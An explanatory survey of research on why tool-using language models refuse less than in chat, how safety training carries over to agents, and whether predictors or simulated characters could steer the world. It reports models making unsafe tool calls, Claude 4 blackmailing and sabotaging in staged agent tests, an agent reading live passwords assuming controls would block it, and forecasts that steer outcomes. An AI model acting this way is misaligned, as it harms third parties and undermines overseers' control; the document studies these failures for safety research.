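A hidden state's refusal activation is how far it extends along r. On harmful requests, the activation was lower with tools than in chat for four of the five models, and about the same for Llama. In all five, a lower activation predicted an unsafe call, with AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to replace the refusal activation with its value on the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13 percent of Llama's unsafe calls, 20 percent of Mistral's, 24 percent of Qwen's, 34 percent of Command R's and 90 percent of Gemma's. The percentages for Gemma and Command R are less certain because these models made few unsafe calls before patching.

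When patching worked, the model usually made no call. In any model, at most 9 percent of the original unsafe calls were replaced by safer ones, such as a request for a patient's record without the protected information. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading. Removing the direction made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. The direction comes from contrasting harmful and benign requests, so in some models it may mostly represent harm, or the topic of the request, without producing refusals.

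Rodríguez and colleagues found that models still encode information about harm when tools are present. A direction fitted on chat prompts separated harmful from benign tool requests with AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same harm reading, a model refused less often with tools than in chat. In chat, five of the eight models were more likely than not to refuse even the requests with the lowest readings in the harmful set. With tools, every model needed a higher reading before refusal became more likely than not. The difference in refusal rates was largest for requests with only mildly harmful readings.

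Their results also suggest a different explanation for the weaker refusal activation that Gupta and colleagues measured. Adding tools moved the hidden states along the harm direction, but no more than along randomly chosen directions. Some of the drop may therefore be part of a general change in the hidden states, which a longer prompt full of tool descriptions could easily cause. The two studies mostly used different models, so this remains a guess.

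A higher threshold for refusal would fit Gong and colleagues' finding that a model in a harness tends to call a tool unless something in the request suppresses the call. It also resembles the value-policy gap, where models chose a worse move despite having information about the better one. None of these experiments shows which stage of training produced the difference.

### Chat and agent tests of newer models

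Most of the open models in these studies are small, and the commercial models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested have newer successors. The best available comparisons for recent models come from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections for single harmful requests and for malicious use of agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's finding that some misuse seen in graphical interfaces was "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces, and it found similar results for Opus 4.5.

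Later cards suggest that safety in text and safety in tool use can change separately. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6, but in the coding tool Claude Code it refused malicious requests much more reliably and also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Yet it almost never attacked outsiders in the AISI scenarios where Mythos 5 often did. Attacking outsiders unprompted is a different failure from complying with a harmful request, so the comparison is loose, but it would be hard to predict either result from the other.

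### Instructions, blocks and steering

A system prompt that stresses safety is the easiest remedy to try. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, it raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for every model, including from 31 to 73 percent for GPT-5.2. Nawal and colleagues tried a safety warning, a tool description that discourages unsafe use, and both together. These reduced the rate of calls on harmful requests by an average of 14.2 percentage points, but models with both in place still made the call on 6 to 72 percent of those requests.

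The harness can also block forbidden calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira did this and removed personal data from the tools' output, the share of runs where a model attempted a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral system prompt. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. This isn't very surprising, because the models got no sign of the block until a call failed.

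A model may also rely on access controls that aren't there. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to comply, but then reasoned that it could use the tools because access controls would stop anything improper. It tried to read four passwords and keys for live systems. The harness blocked those calls, but another version of the same test would have allowed them.

Steering along the refusal direction was less precise. When Gupta and colleagues steered Mistral and Llama strongly enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls, they also stopped 87 to 90 percent of calls on benign requests. Weaker steering worked better in Mistral, lowering unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful requests without reducing tool use on benign ones.

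### Training on text that does carry over

Safety training that contains no tool calls can still reduce tool calls on harmful requests in some models. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers, none of which contained a tool call. Three models then made fewer calls on new harmful requests. The rate dropped by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all three still called the tool on at least 94.9 percent of benign requests.

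The other four models didn't give clear results. Two stopped calling the tool on benign requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one made fewer harmful calls but also fewer benign ones. The researchers trained each model only once, with a single recipe, so this is a pilot study, but it is enough to show that refusals learned only in text can sometimes carry over to tool calls.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience at Anthropic. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, but it didn't stop Claude 4 from blackmailing people in fictional tests where it acted as an agent. They attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in this training, and less to rewards elsewhere in training that might have encouraged it.

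They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the average rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent.

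Another dataset worked equally well with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, even though it contained only chats. In each chat, a user asked for advice on an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

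Chat training failed to prevent misbehaviour with tools in one case and nearly eliminated it in the other. Both sets of training data were text without tool calls, which suggests that what a model learns from the text matters at least as much as whether the training includes actions. But these tests concern misconduct that no user requested, whereas the studies of refusal concern harmful requests from users. The scenarios were also staged, so a low rate of misbehaviour in them doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling the test improved results on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of tests, while training on the advice chats improved results on both.

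In one experiment, training on constitution-based documents and stories about AI systems that behave well also lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour, before the usual alignment training, substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents.

Kutasov and colleagues also added tool descriptions to their existing reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness and varied the system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help answer them, but misbehaviour in the agent tests fell substantially. If visible tools make a model less likely to refuse, as Rodríguez and colleagues found, then harmlessness training with tools in view may restore some of the lost refusals, even when the model never has to call a tool.

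## The argument that nothing rewards a predictor for steering the world

Refusals and simulation beliefs are things a model has learned. Some safety arguments start instead from what training could have rewarded, and the best known of them holds that a model trained to predict text has no reason to influence the world:

1. Training scores each prediction against a fixed text.
2. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts.
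3. So no update favours a prediction because of its effects.
4. So the trained model doesn't choose its outputs for their effects.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the classic form of this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They imagine a purely predictive model as myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. Such a model wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would.

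Hubinger and colleagues assume myopia rather than derive it from the training. They warn that if all we know about a model is that it learned from a prediction task, it could behave in any way on inputs unlike its training data. One possibility they list is that a language model might be an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a current version of this argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their proposed predictor can forecast what its own answers would cause, but training never selects a predictor based on those consequences.

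### Myopic outputs and myopic computation

Wu, Morris and Levine used "myopic" differently, to mean a network trained without any reward for preparing for later tokens. Ordinary pretraining does reward such preparation, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because the preparation happens inside the network and doesn't change the training text.

A myopic predictor can still write as if it were looking ahead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end a line with "rabbit", it wrote words that led up to the rhyme, which looks like choosing early outputs to make a later one easier. Poets do this too, so the best prediction of a poet's next word takes the coming rhyme into account. (The model also had training beyond pretraining, so the habit may have other sources.) Myopia, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, therefore allows a model to plan, as long as the plan makes each word a better prediction.

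### What a harness adds

Carrying out a model's output doesn't change its weights, so the first three steps hold equally for a pretrained model in a harness and one in a chat window. But in a harness, the model's outputs determine much of what it reads next, whereas in pretraining it just reads the next piece of the text.

This gives the model an opportunity it never had in training. Suppose command C always prints "done", and command D prints one of 1,000 equally likely codes. The log loss of a prediction, in nats, is −ln of the probability it gave to what came next. A good predictor has a loss of 0 on C's result and ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 on D's. If the training text contains each command half the time, the average loss on the results is about 3.45. The probabilities the model gave to the commands don't affect this average, because the text already contains one command or the other.

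Now suppose that a developer lets the model write the commands and scores it on how well it predicts the results. If c is the probability that the model writes C, its average loss on the results is

6.9 × (1 − c).

The model can bring this quantity to zero by always writing C. Pretraining never computes it, so pretraining doesn't reward the model for keeping its surroundings predictable, even though a model in a harness could keep them predictable.

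### A forecast with two true values

Performative predictions are those that change the probability of what they predict. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that supervised learning assumes a fixed data distribution, an assumption that fails when people act on predictions. Researchers have worked out the incentives most fully for published forecasts.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version, most depositors stay if the published probability of failure is below 0.5, and the bank then fails with probability 0.20. If it is 0.5 or higher, they withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.98.

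| Published probability | Actual probability after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.50** |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| **0.98** | **0.98** | **0.10** |

Two forecasts, 0.20 and 0.98, are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. For a self-consistent forecast p, the expected loss is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

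which is small when p is close to 0 or 1. A predictor that chose between the two by score would publish 0.98 and bring about a failure that was otherwise unlikely. It wouldn't need any preference about banks, only a preference for outcomes that are nearly certain.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) explains a result from the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who showed in 1954 that at least one self-consistent value exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. There are often several, and the original bank example has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

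Choosing by score can also make a forecast false. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models forecasts that pull the outcome toward themselves with the formula

actual probability = αp + (1 − α)b,

where b is the probability without a forecast and α is the forecast's influence. Take b = 0.3 and α = 0.5, and score the forecast by its squared error. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.3, with an expected error of 0.21. But the expected error of publishing p works out as 0.15 + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 0. The predictor would do best by calling the event impossible, after which it would happen 15 percent of the time.

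Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### Why gradient descent doesn't choose the near-certain failure

A model that learns from a fixed archive of old bank failures can't change what happened to those banks, so it never gets a lower loss by causing one. What if a developer updates it on the outcomes of its own published forecasts? Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that ordinary gradient descent still doesn't reward the forecast for its influence. If q = f(p) is the actual probability after publishing p, and ℓ(p, q) is the expected loss, the full effect of a small change in p is

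dℓ/dp = ∂ℓ/∂p + (∂ℓ/∂q) f′(p).

The second term would reward the predictor for moving q. Ordinary gradient descent waits for the outcome, treats it as given, and differentiates only the loss on that outcome. On average this yields the first term alone, which for log loss is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

Each update therefore moves the forecast toward the actual probability, on average. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 0.40 drifts down to 0.20 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.60 drifts up to 0.98. The starting point alone determines which forecast it reaches, even though 0.98 would score better.

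The second predictor helps to ruin the bank even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. The argument rules out an incentive to cause the failure, but a forecast can also be self-fulfilling by accident.

Something similar can happen between generations of models, because even if each training run uses a fixed text, that text can describe events that earlier predictions influenced. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites a finding that when people rely too heavily on a model's predictions, retraining the model on the resulting data raises its rate of false positives. Repeated retraining can entrench a forecast even if no one selected it for its score.

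### Procedures that could make the choice

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a content recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can improve its predictions by learning what users like, or by changing who its users are and what they like. The paper calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. In the bank example, the better score at 0.98 is a hidden incentive for a predictor that learns by ordinary gradient descent.

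Selection among models can reveal it. Suppose a developer trains ten predictors by gradient descent, uses each in a different town, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. If one has drifted to 0.98, the developer will probably keep it. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about an automatic search over training settings that judges each setting by its predictor's total loss in use.

Picking the best of eight finished models conveys at most three bits of information, though. It can favour models that already steer the world, but it is unlikely to build a complicated steering strategy from scratch. A long search that repeatedly copies and alters the best models could do so much more easily.

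Reinforcement learning can select between predictions within a single model. Suppose a predictor publishes 0.20 half the time and 0.98 the other half, for an average loss of about 0.30. If the reward is the negative of the loss, the usual policy-gradient update makes 0.98 more likely, because 0.98 gets a higher reward than average. The update doesn't require any information about how depositors respond. Outcome training works the same way.

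Filtering for success is easier to overlook, because every update can be ordinary text prediction. In the earlier example of a broken program, the model writes command A 80 percent of the time and command B 20 percent. A works 30 percent of the time and B works 90 percent. A developer collects many runs, discards the failures, and trains the model to imitate the rest. On average, 42 of every 100 runs succeed and 18 of those use B, so B's probability rises from 20 to 43 percent. Repeating the procedure twice raises it to 69 and then 87 percent. Each round scores predictions against a fixed text, as in step 1, but the developer chose that text by its effects.

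A model trained only on historical data could also come to steer through generalisation, when it moves to a setting where it can affect the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this as one of four ways performative prediction could arise without a gradient that runs through outcomes. The other three are an internal search for the prediction with the best expected score, selection pressures such as economic competition, and training methods that don't use gradients.

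### Changing how predictors are scored

If the scoring rule creates the problem, a different one might remove it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this works in a limited case, where a question has two possible answers and there is a known bound on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Some scoring rule then brings the best forecast as close to self-consistent as desired.

That rule is hard to use because the penalty for a given error has to vary enormously with the probability. A model might then learn to be more careful near two-thirds than near one-half. For questions with three or more answers, no scoring rule gives an equally close guarantee. Even the rule for two answers still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent value. In the bank example, it would keep the forecast close to honest, but the predictor would still favour one of 0.20 and 0.98 over the other.

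Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. One group of patients has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No forecast for this group can match the resulting risk, because a forecast above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 90 percent. Gradient descent would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that optimised its score would forecast exactly 70 percent, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90 percent of the group would die.

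The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but this creates a different incentive. The predictor scores better on a 90 percent risk (an expected log loss of 0.33) than on a 20 percent risk (0.50). It therefore does best by reporting 90 percent without extra care and a still higher figure with it, which would lead the hospital to withhold the extra care.

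Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors and score each one against the others:

score of predictor i = accuracy of i − average accuracy of the others,

with accuracy measured only for the action that the hospital takes. Making the outcome easier to predict now helps every predictor equally, so it gains none of them anything. Together with a suitable rule for choosing among their forecasts, this makes honesty an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the hospital takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true risks. In a toy environment, training with this score also removed manipulation that the models had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the original incentive.

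The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that a decision-maker, separate from the predictors, sticks to the rule. An agent using written simulation has something like this separation, because the model predicts the result of each candidate command before the harness runs one. Rewarding such a model for accurate predictions about the command that was run would create the hospital's problem, since the model could make a useful but unpredictable command look bad. Hudson's score might help there, but it has no obvious use for an ordinary tool call, where the output is the action.

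In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) accepts that a forecast can influence the outcome, but tries to stop the predictor from choosing among forecasts that would make themselves accurate. He considers a founder who asks about her startup's chance of success, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't help, because she will read it. Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of values that a mathematical rule fixes in advance.

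In Heitzig's worked version, one rule gives a set that includes 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, while another gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The second answer treats all three values equally but gives the founder very little information. He accepts that choosing the rule is a real decision, but the designer makes it, not the predictor.

### From no reward to no steering

The weakest part of the argument is the step from training to the trained model. An update that doesn't reward steering doesn't necessarily discourage it. Suppose one predictor reports its estimate of the probability that a bank will fail, and another searches for whichever report would have the lowest loss, taking into account how the report would affect the outcome. On an archive of old bank failures, the two give the same answers and have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor either one. They differ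 only once their forecasts are published and can affect whether a bank fails.

The search adds complexity that training doesn't reward, so a network will probably become the simpler predictor instead, though this isn't certain. A capable network might develop general-purpose search because it helps predict chess games or mathematical proofs, and then apply that search to its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply to the worry about such inner optimisers with a bound:

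P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random, untrained predictors at any given level of loss, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. But it doesn't measure either quantity, and the theorem depends on C being small. If general capability makes coordinated errors more likely, training could raise C without rewarding steering.

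The bound also can't simply be applied to existing language models, because it covers a different kind of model. The proposed predictor learns from statements labelled by their source, and a check screens its outputs for harm. Bengio and colleagues propose this design partly because they think ordinary pretraining can teach a model to imitate human drives.

Imitation is probably the gap in the last step that matters more in practice. The training text is fixed, but much of it comes from people who were trying to influence someone. A model that accurately predicts a fundraiser's next message will write something persuasive. Training favoured those words because they matched the text, but the fundraiser chose them to persuade. Hubinger and colleagues make an exception for predicting an agent, which covers this case and, for a model trained on human writing, a great many others.

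### Pretrained models and outcome-trained agents

There is still little reason to expect a pretrained model in a harness to prefer predictable inputs, because nothing in its training rewarded it for making its own future inputs easier to predict. A researcher could test this by having the model choose between two commands that suit a task equally well and appear equally often in similar text, where only one has a predictable result. A consistent preference for that command would count against the argument, though the researcher would have to rule out that people have the same preference. This narrow conclusion doesn't cover steering that the model imitates, or commands that do damage because the model predicted badly.

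Outcome training breaks the argument at step 2, because the text that determines the score now depends on what the model wrote. Training then reinforces outputs for their effects. The reward determines which effects, and they need not include making the world more predictable. Developers usually mask tool results out of the update, so an agent gains nothing by making those results easy to predict. Some methods add a loss for predicting tool results, but they generally treat the results as given, as gradient descent does with the bank's outcomes, so they don't reward the agent for choosing actions whose results are easy to predict.

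The incentive to steer the world returns if a developer includes predictive accuracy in the reward for the whole run, as Zhang and colleagues did with their keyword reward. An agent can also earn that reward by making its forecasts come true.

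## The argument that a model only imitates people or plays characters

A pretrained model gets no reward for influencing the world, but it learns to reproduce the writing of people who were trying to influence it. Some people still find this reassuring, for one of two reasons.

The imitation argument is that if a model accurately predicts what people do, then in a harness it will behave roughly as they would have. Most engineers don't wipe their employer's backups, so by this reasoning the model won't either.

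The character argument holds that the network only produces characters, much as a novelist does, and that any goals belong to the characters rather than to the network.

Either argument could be right while the other is wrong. A network without goals could play a saboteur, and a network with a hidden goal could imitate a careful engineer to further that goal. The imitation argument is a prediction about what an agent will do, so it can fail when the model starts acting, but the character argument implies nothing about behaviour until somebody specifies the character.

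### Characters and the network that produces them

The best-known version of the character argument is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay about models like GPT-3. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, though a wrong answer shows a gap in the student's knowledge rather than a flaw in physics. In the same way, the network is a simulator, a fixed rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text are simulacra, the things it simulates. The rule will continue a story about a villain as readily as one about his victim, and the villain's plan will fail if the story is heading that way.

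The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence up to its own.

*Simulators* uses a version of the argument about rewards to argue against a goal in the network. An agent that valued accurate prediction would try to make its text more predictable, improve itself, and avoid being shut down, but GPT's training never rewarded any of this. *Simulators* leaves open whether a network trained to predict might end up with some other objective.

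Suppose a model in a harness is continuing a transcript in which a resentful administrator wipes a company's backups. Although only the character has a grudge, the harness runs the command and deletes the real backups. *Simulators* concedes the point when it asks, "aren't actions what ultimately matter?" It also notes that GPT was confined to text because of how people chose to use it.

The tools available to a character determine which of its acts have real effects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model has no body, so it could not make the delivery. If the same character had placed an order with a supplier through a working tool, the order would have been real, even though the promise and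 the order could appear in the same transcript.

The real effects of a model's output don't show whether the network has goals. The network may do the same computation whether or not software runs the result, so output that wipes backups is no better evidence of a goal in the network than a story about wiping backups. WillPetillo (2025) argues in *Simulators vs Agents* that a model may behave well because it simulates something aligned, without being aligned itself. If so, good behavior as one character is weak evidence of how the model will behave when its context calls for a different one.

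### Whether the Assistant accounts for everything

Developers now train their models to play mainly one character, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that later training selects and refines this one, which they call the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

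This explains why models trained to write insecure code for ordinary programming requests also started to express a desire to harm people, and why training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Slipping a vulnerability into somebody's program suggests malice, unlike supplying one on request, which suggests only obedience. By the same reasoning, rewarding an agent for a deceptive tool call could change much more than how it uses that tool.

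Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in such a system. They describe a range of views, including these three:

| View | Where goals can come from | What a developer would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | The Assistant's character |
| Router | The characters, and a simple mechanism that chooses among them | Also which character appears in which context |
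| Shoggoth (a fictional monster) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | Also goals that the Assistant's behaviour may not reveal |

On the router view, a system can deceive people even though none of its characters lies. In one example, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial is sincere.

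The evidence on these views is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a purely pretrained model might. This is evidence against the network having strong goals of its own, since such goals should also appear outside conversations.

Another experiment counts against pure prediction. The researchers wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. They ended the message just before the result and had the model continue it. In one version, where heads led to the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias held across 50 variants, while the pretrained model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from usually gave each side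 about 50 percent.

Marks and colleagues can explain this as a preference of the network, as the Assistant's traits carrying over into other text, or as a general tendency to predict stories that go the Assistant's way. Any of these could be a problem for an agent that writes out what each command would do before choosing one. If the bias extends to predictions of tool results, the agent will overestimate its chances of getting the results the Assistant prefers. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only coin flips, but it would be easy to test.

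Networks can also acquire goals without imitating characters. Some have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without any human examples. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, because that is simpler than learning goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They also think that much larger amounts of later training could weaken this expectation. Their impression is that the Assistant character was no worse a guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they don't report a measurement.

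### Reading one's own action as evidence

Suppose the Assistant character accounts for all of the model's behavior and closely resembles a competent, well-meaning engineer. It could still act worse than the engineer would, because the text it learned from leaves out much of what the engineer knows.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, to show how imitating an expert can go wrong. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand. It correctly learns that the box she opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the chance is one half.

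They call this self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, which would be correct if the expert had acted.

The same thing can happen to an agent repairing a program. Suppose that fault A and fault B are equally likely, and that experts choose the matching repair 90 percent of the time because they have seen a diagnosis that isn't in the transcript. The model has no diagnosis, so it writes repair A or repair B with equal probability. If it writes repair A, it then gives fault A a probability of 0.9, because repair A goes with fault A nine times out of ten in the experts' transcripts. But the model chose at random, so its choice is not evidence about the fault, and the right probability is still 0.5.

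Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, meaning that something outside the usual causes set its value, so that the value is no evidence about those causes. If θ is the fault, a the repair and o the result, the two ways of updating are

- as evidence: P(θ given a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a given θ) P(o given θ, a)
- as an intervention: P(θ given do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o given θ, a).

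The only difference is the middle factor, which measures how strongly an expert's choice points to the fault. Now suppose that the model runs repair A and gets an error message, which has a probability of 0.05 if the fault is A and 0.95 if it is B. The probability of fault A becomes

- as evidence: (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32
- as an intervention: (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05.

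The model has changed its estimate, but far too little. If we assume for simplicity that experts choose the matching repair 90 percent of the time at every attempt, the model will try repair A again with probability 0.36, instead of the 0.14 that correct reasoning would give. Trying it again also restores most of the model's misplaced confidence.

| Latest event | Probability of fault A, reading its own actions as evidence | Probability of fault A, treating them as interventions |
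|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The model writes repair A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The error message appears | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| The model writes repair A again | **0.81** | **0.05** |

Ortega and colleagues show the same pattern with five slot machines, one that pays out 75 percent of the time and four that pay out 25 percent of the time. Their expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time. They ran the imitator three times with each way of updating, for 20 rounds per run. When the imitator treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two runs. In one of these, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run. Six runs are too few to establish how often the imitator settles on a wrong machine, but they illustrate the mechanism.

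More accurate prediction doesn't remove the bias, because 0.9 is the correct prediction for the experts' transcripts. Ortega and colleagues stress that the bias remains no matter how large the model is or how much data it has.

The size of the effect depends on who wrote the text. If half the authors had been guessing, repair A would indicate fault A only 70 percent of the time. A model might reduce the effect by writing "I haven't diagnosed this yet, so I'll just try repair A". People who write that are usually guessing, so an accurate predictor should treat the choice as weak evidence about the fault.

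Self-delusion could also help explain why Mythos 5 increasingly described the software maintainer as simulated as its attack went on in the UK AI Security Institute's replays. Security professionals normally attack only systems they have permission to attack, so in their records an attack is evidence of permission. The institute didn't test this explanation, and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would produce a similar pattern. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that a script had chosen its earlier commands at random. If the model were misreading its own actions as evidence, it should then become less confident that the maintainer was simulated.

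### When the problem vanishes

Self-delusion can occur only when a hidden fact influenced the expert's action. If the diagnosis is in the context, the choice of repair gives no further evidence about the fault, and both ways of updating give the same answer. An agent that reads the logs before it attempts a repair is therefore much less likely to make this mistake than one that starts with a guess. The problem also becomes negligible when the results are informative enough. If the error message could never appear with fault A, the model would rule out fault A as soon as the message appeared, however confident it had been.

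Training can remove the problem too. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model predicts the expert's next action and then acts. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what she would have done, and the update makes that action more probable. The episode then continues from the model's action, not the expert's. Because the model's past actions carry no information about the hidden fact in these episodes, the model learns not to treat them as evidence.

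This method needs an expert who is available during training. A fixed archive of recordings isn't enough, because a recording is useless once the model acts differently from the person in it. The developer can't switch to another recording in which somebody took the model's action, since that person may have been dealing with a different fault.

Outcome training should also help, because a model that keeps trying the wrong repair earns less reward. Training a model to predict the tool results in its own runs should help too. Its commands in those runs depend only on its context and random sampling, so a fact outside the context can't have influenced them.

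Filtering those runs for success can bring the problem back. Suppose the model picks repairs at random and a developer keeps only the runs without an error message. Among these, repair A goes with fault A 95 percent of the time, even though the model's choice didn't depend on the fault. A model trained to imitate these runs would become even more confident in its guesses than before. Keeping runs in which the model failed at first and then corrected itself would reduce this bias.

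### Predicting what an action will do

The same confusion can affect an agent that predicts the results of its commands. For example, a shop's staff might mark an order as paid only after the bank confirms the payment, while the warehouse ships only confirmed orders. Shipment would always follow the mark in the shop's records, so a model that learned from them would predict that marking any order as paid leads to shipment. But if the bank has confirmed 60 percent of the waiting orders, and the agent marks one at random without seeing the confirmations, that order has only a 60 percent chance of shipping.

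Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, analyse this problem for agents that work with several connected services. They distinguish an observational prediction, which is about what usually follows an action in the records, from an interventional prediction, which is about what follows when the agent takes the action itself. They prove that the expected squared error of the best observational predictor is at least the squared difference between its prediction and the true average under intervention. In the shop, that is

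(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

More records of the same kind can't reduce this. An error about one service can also carry over to the services that depend on it, where it may grow, shrink or cancel out.

Their remedy is to learn the links between services from the agent's own actions. The system notes what changes elsewhere after each action, and checks whether the same response recurs in the same direction and with the same delay. If an action really occurs in a share q of N trials, and the system detects its effect in a share r of those, the chance of missing any of E real links is at most

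E × exp(−Nqr).

With ten links, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 14 trials per link bring this below 5 percent. The formula covers only missed links, not false ones.

Song and Cai report that their method improved agents' planning, most clearly in environments with structured tools. This is some evidence that the distinction matters for current agents. The improvement doesn't isolate the effect of hidden causes, because the method can also check a command's prerequisites before running it, which would help even an agent whose predictions were already correct.

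### Small mistakes over many steps

An imitator can also fail when no information is hidden from it. In a harness, a wrong command changes both the context and the environment, and the model has to choose its next command from that new state. If the experts it imitates never made that mistake, it has no examples of how to recover from it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors can compound. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as about T²ε. This is because it has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step.

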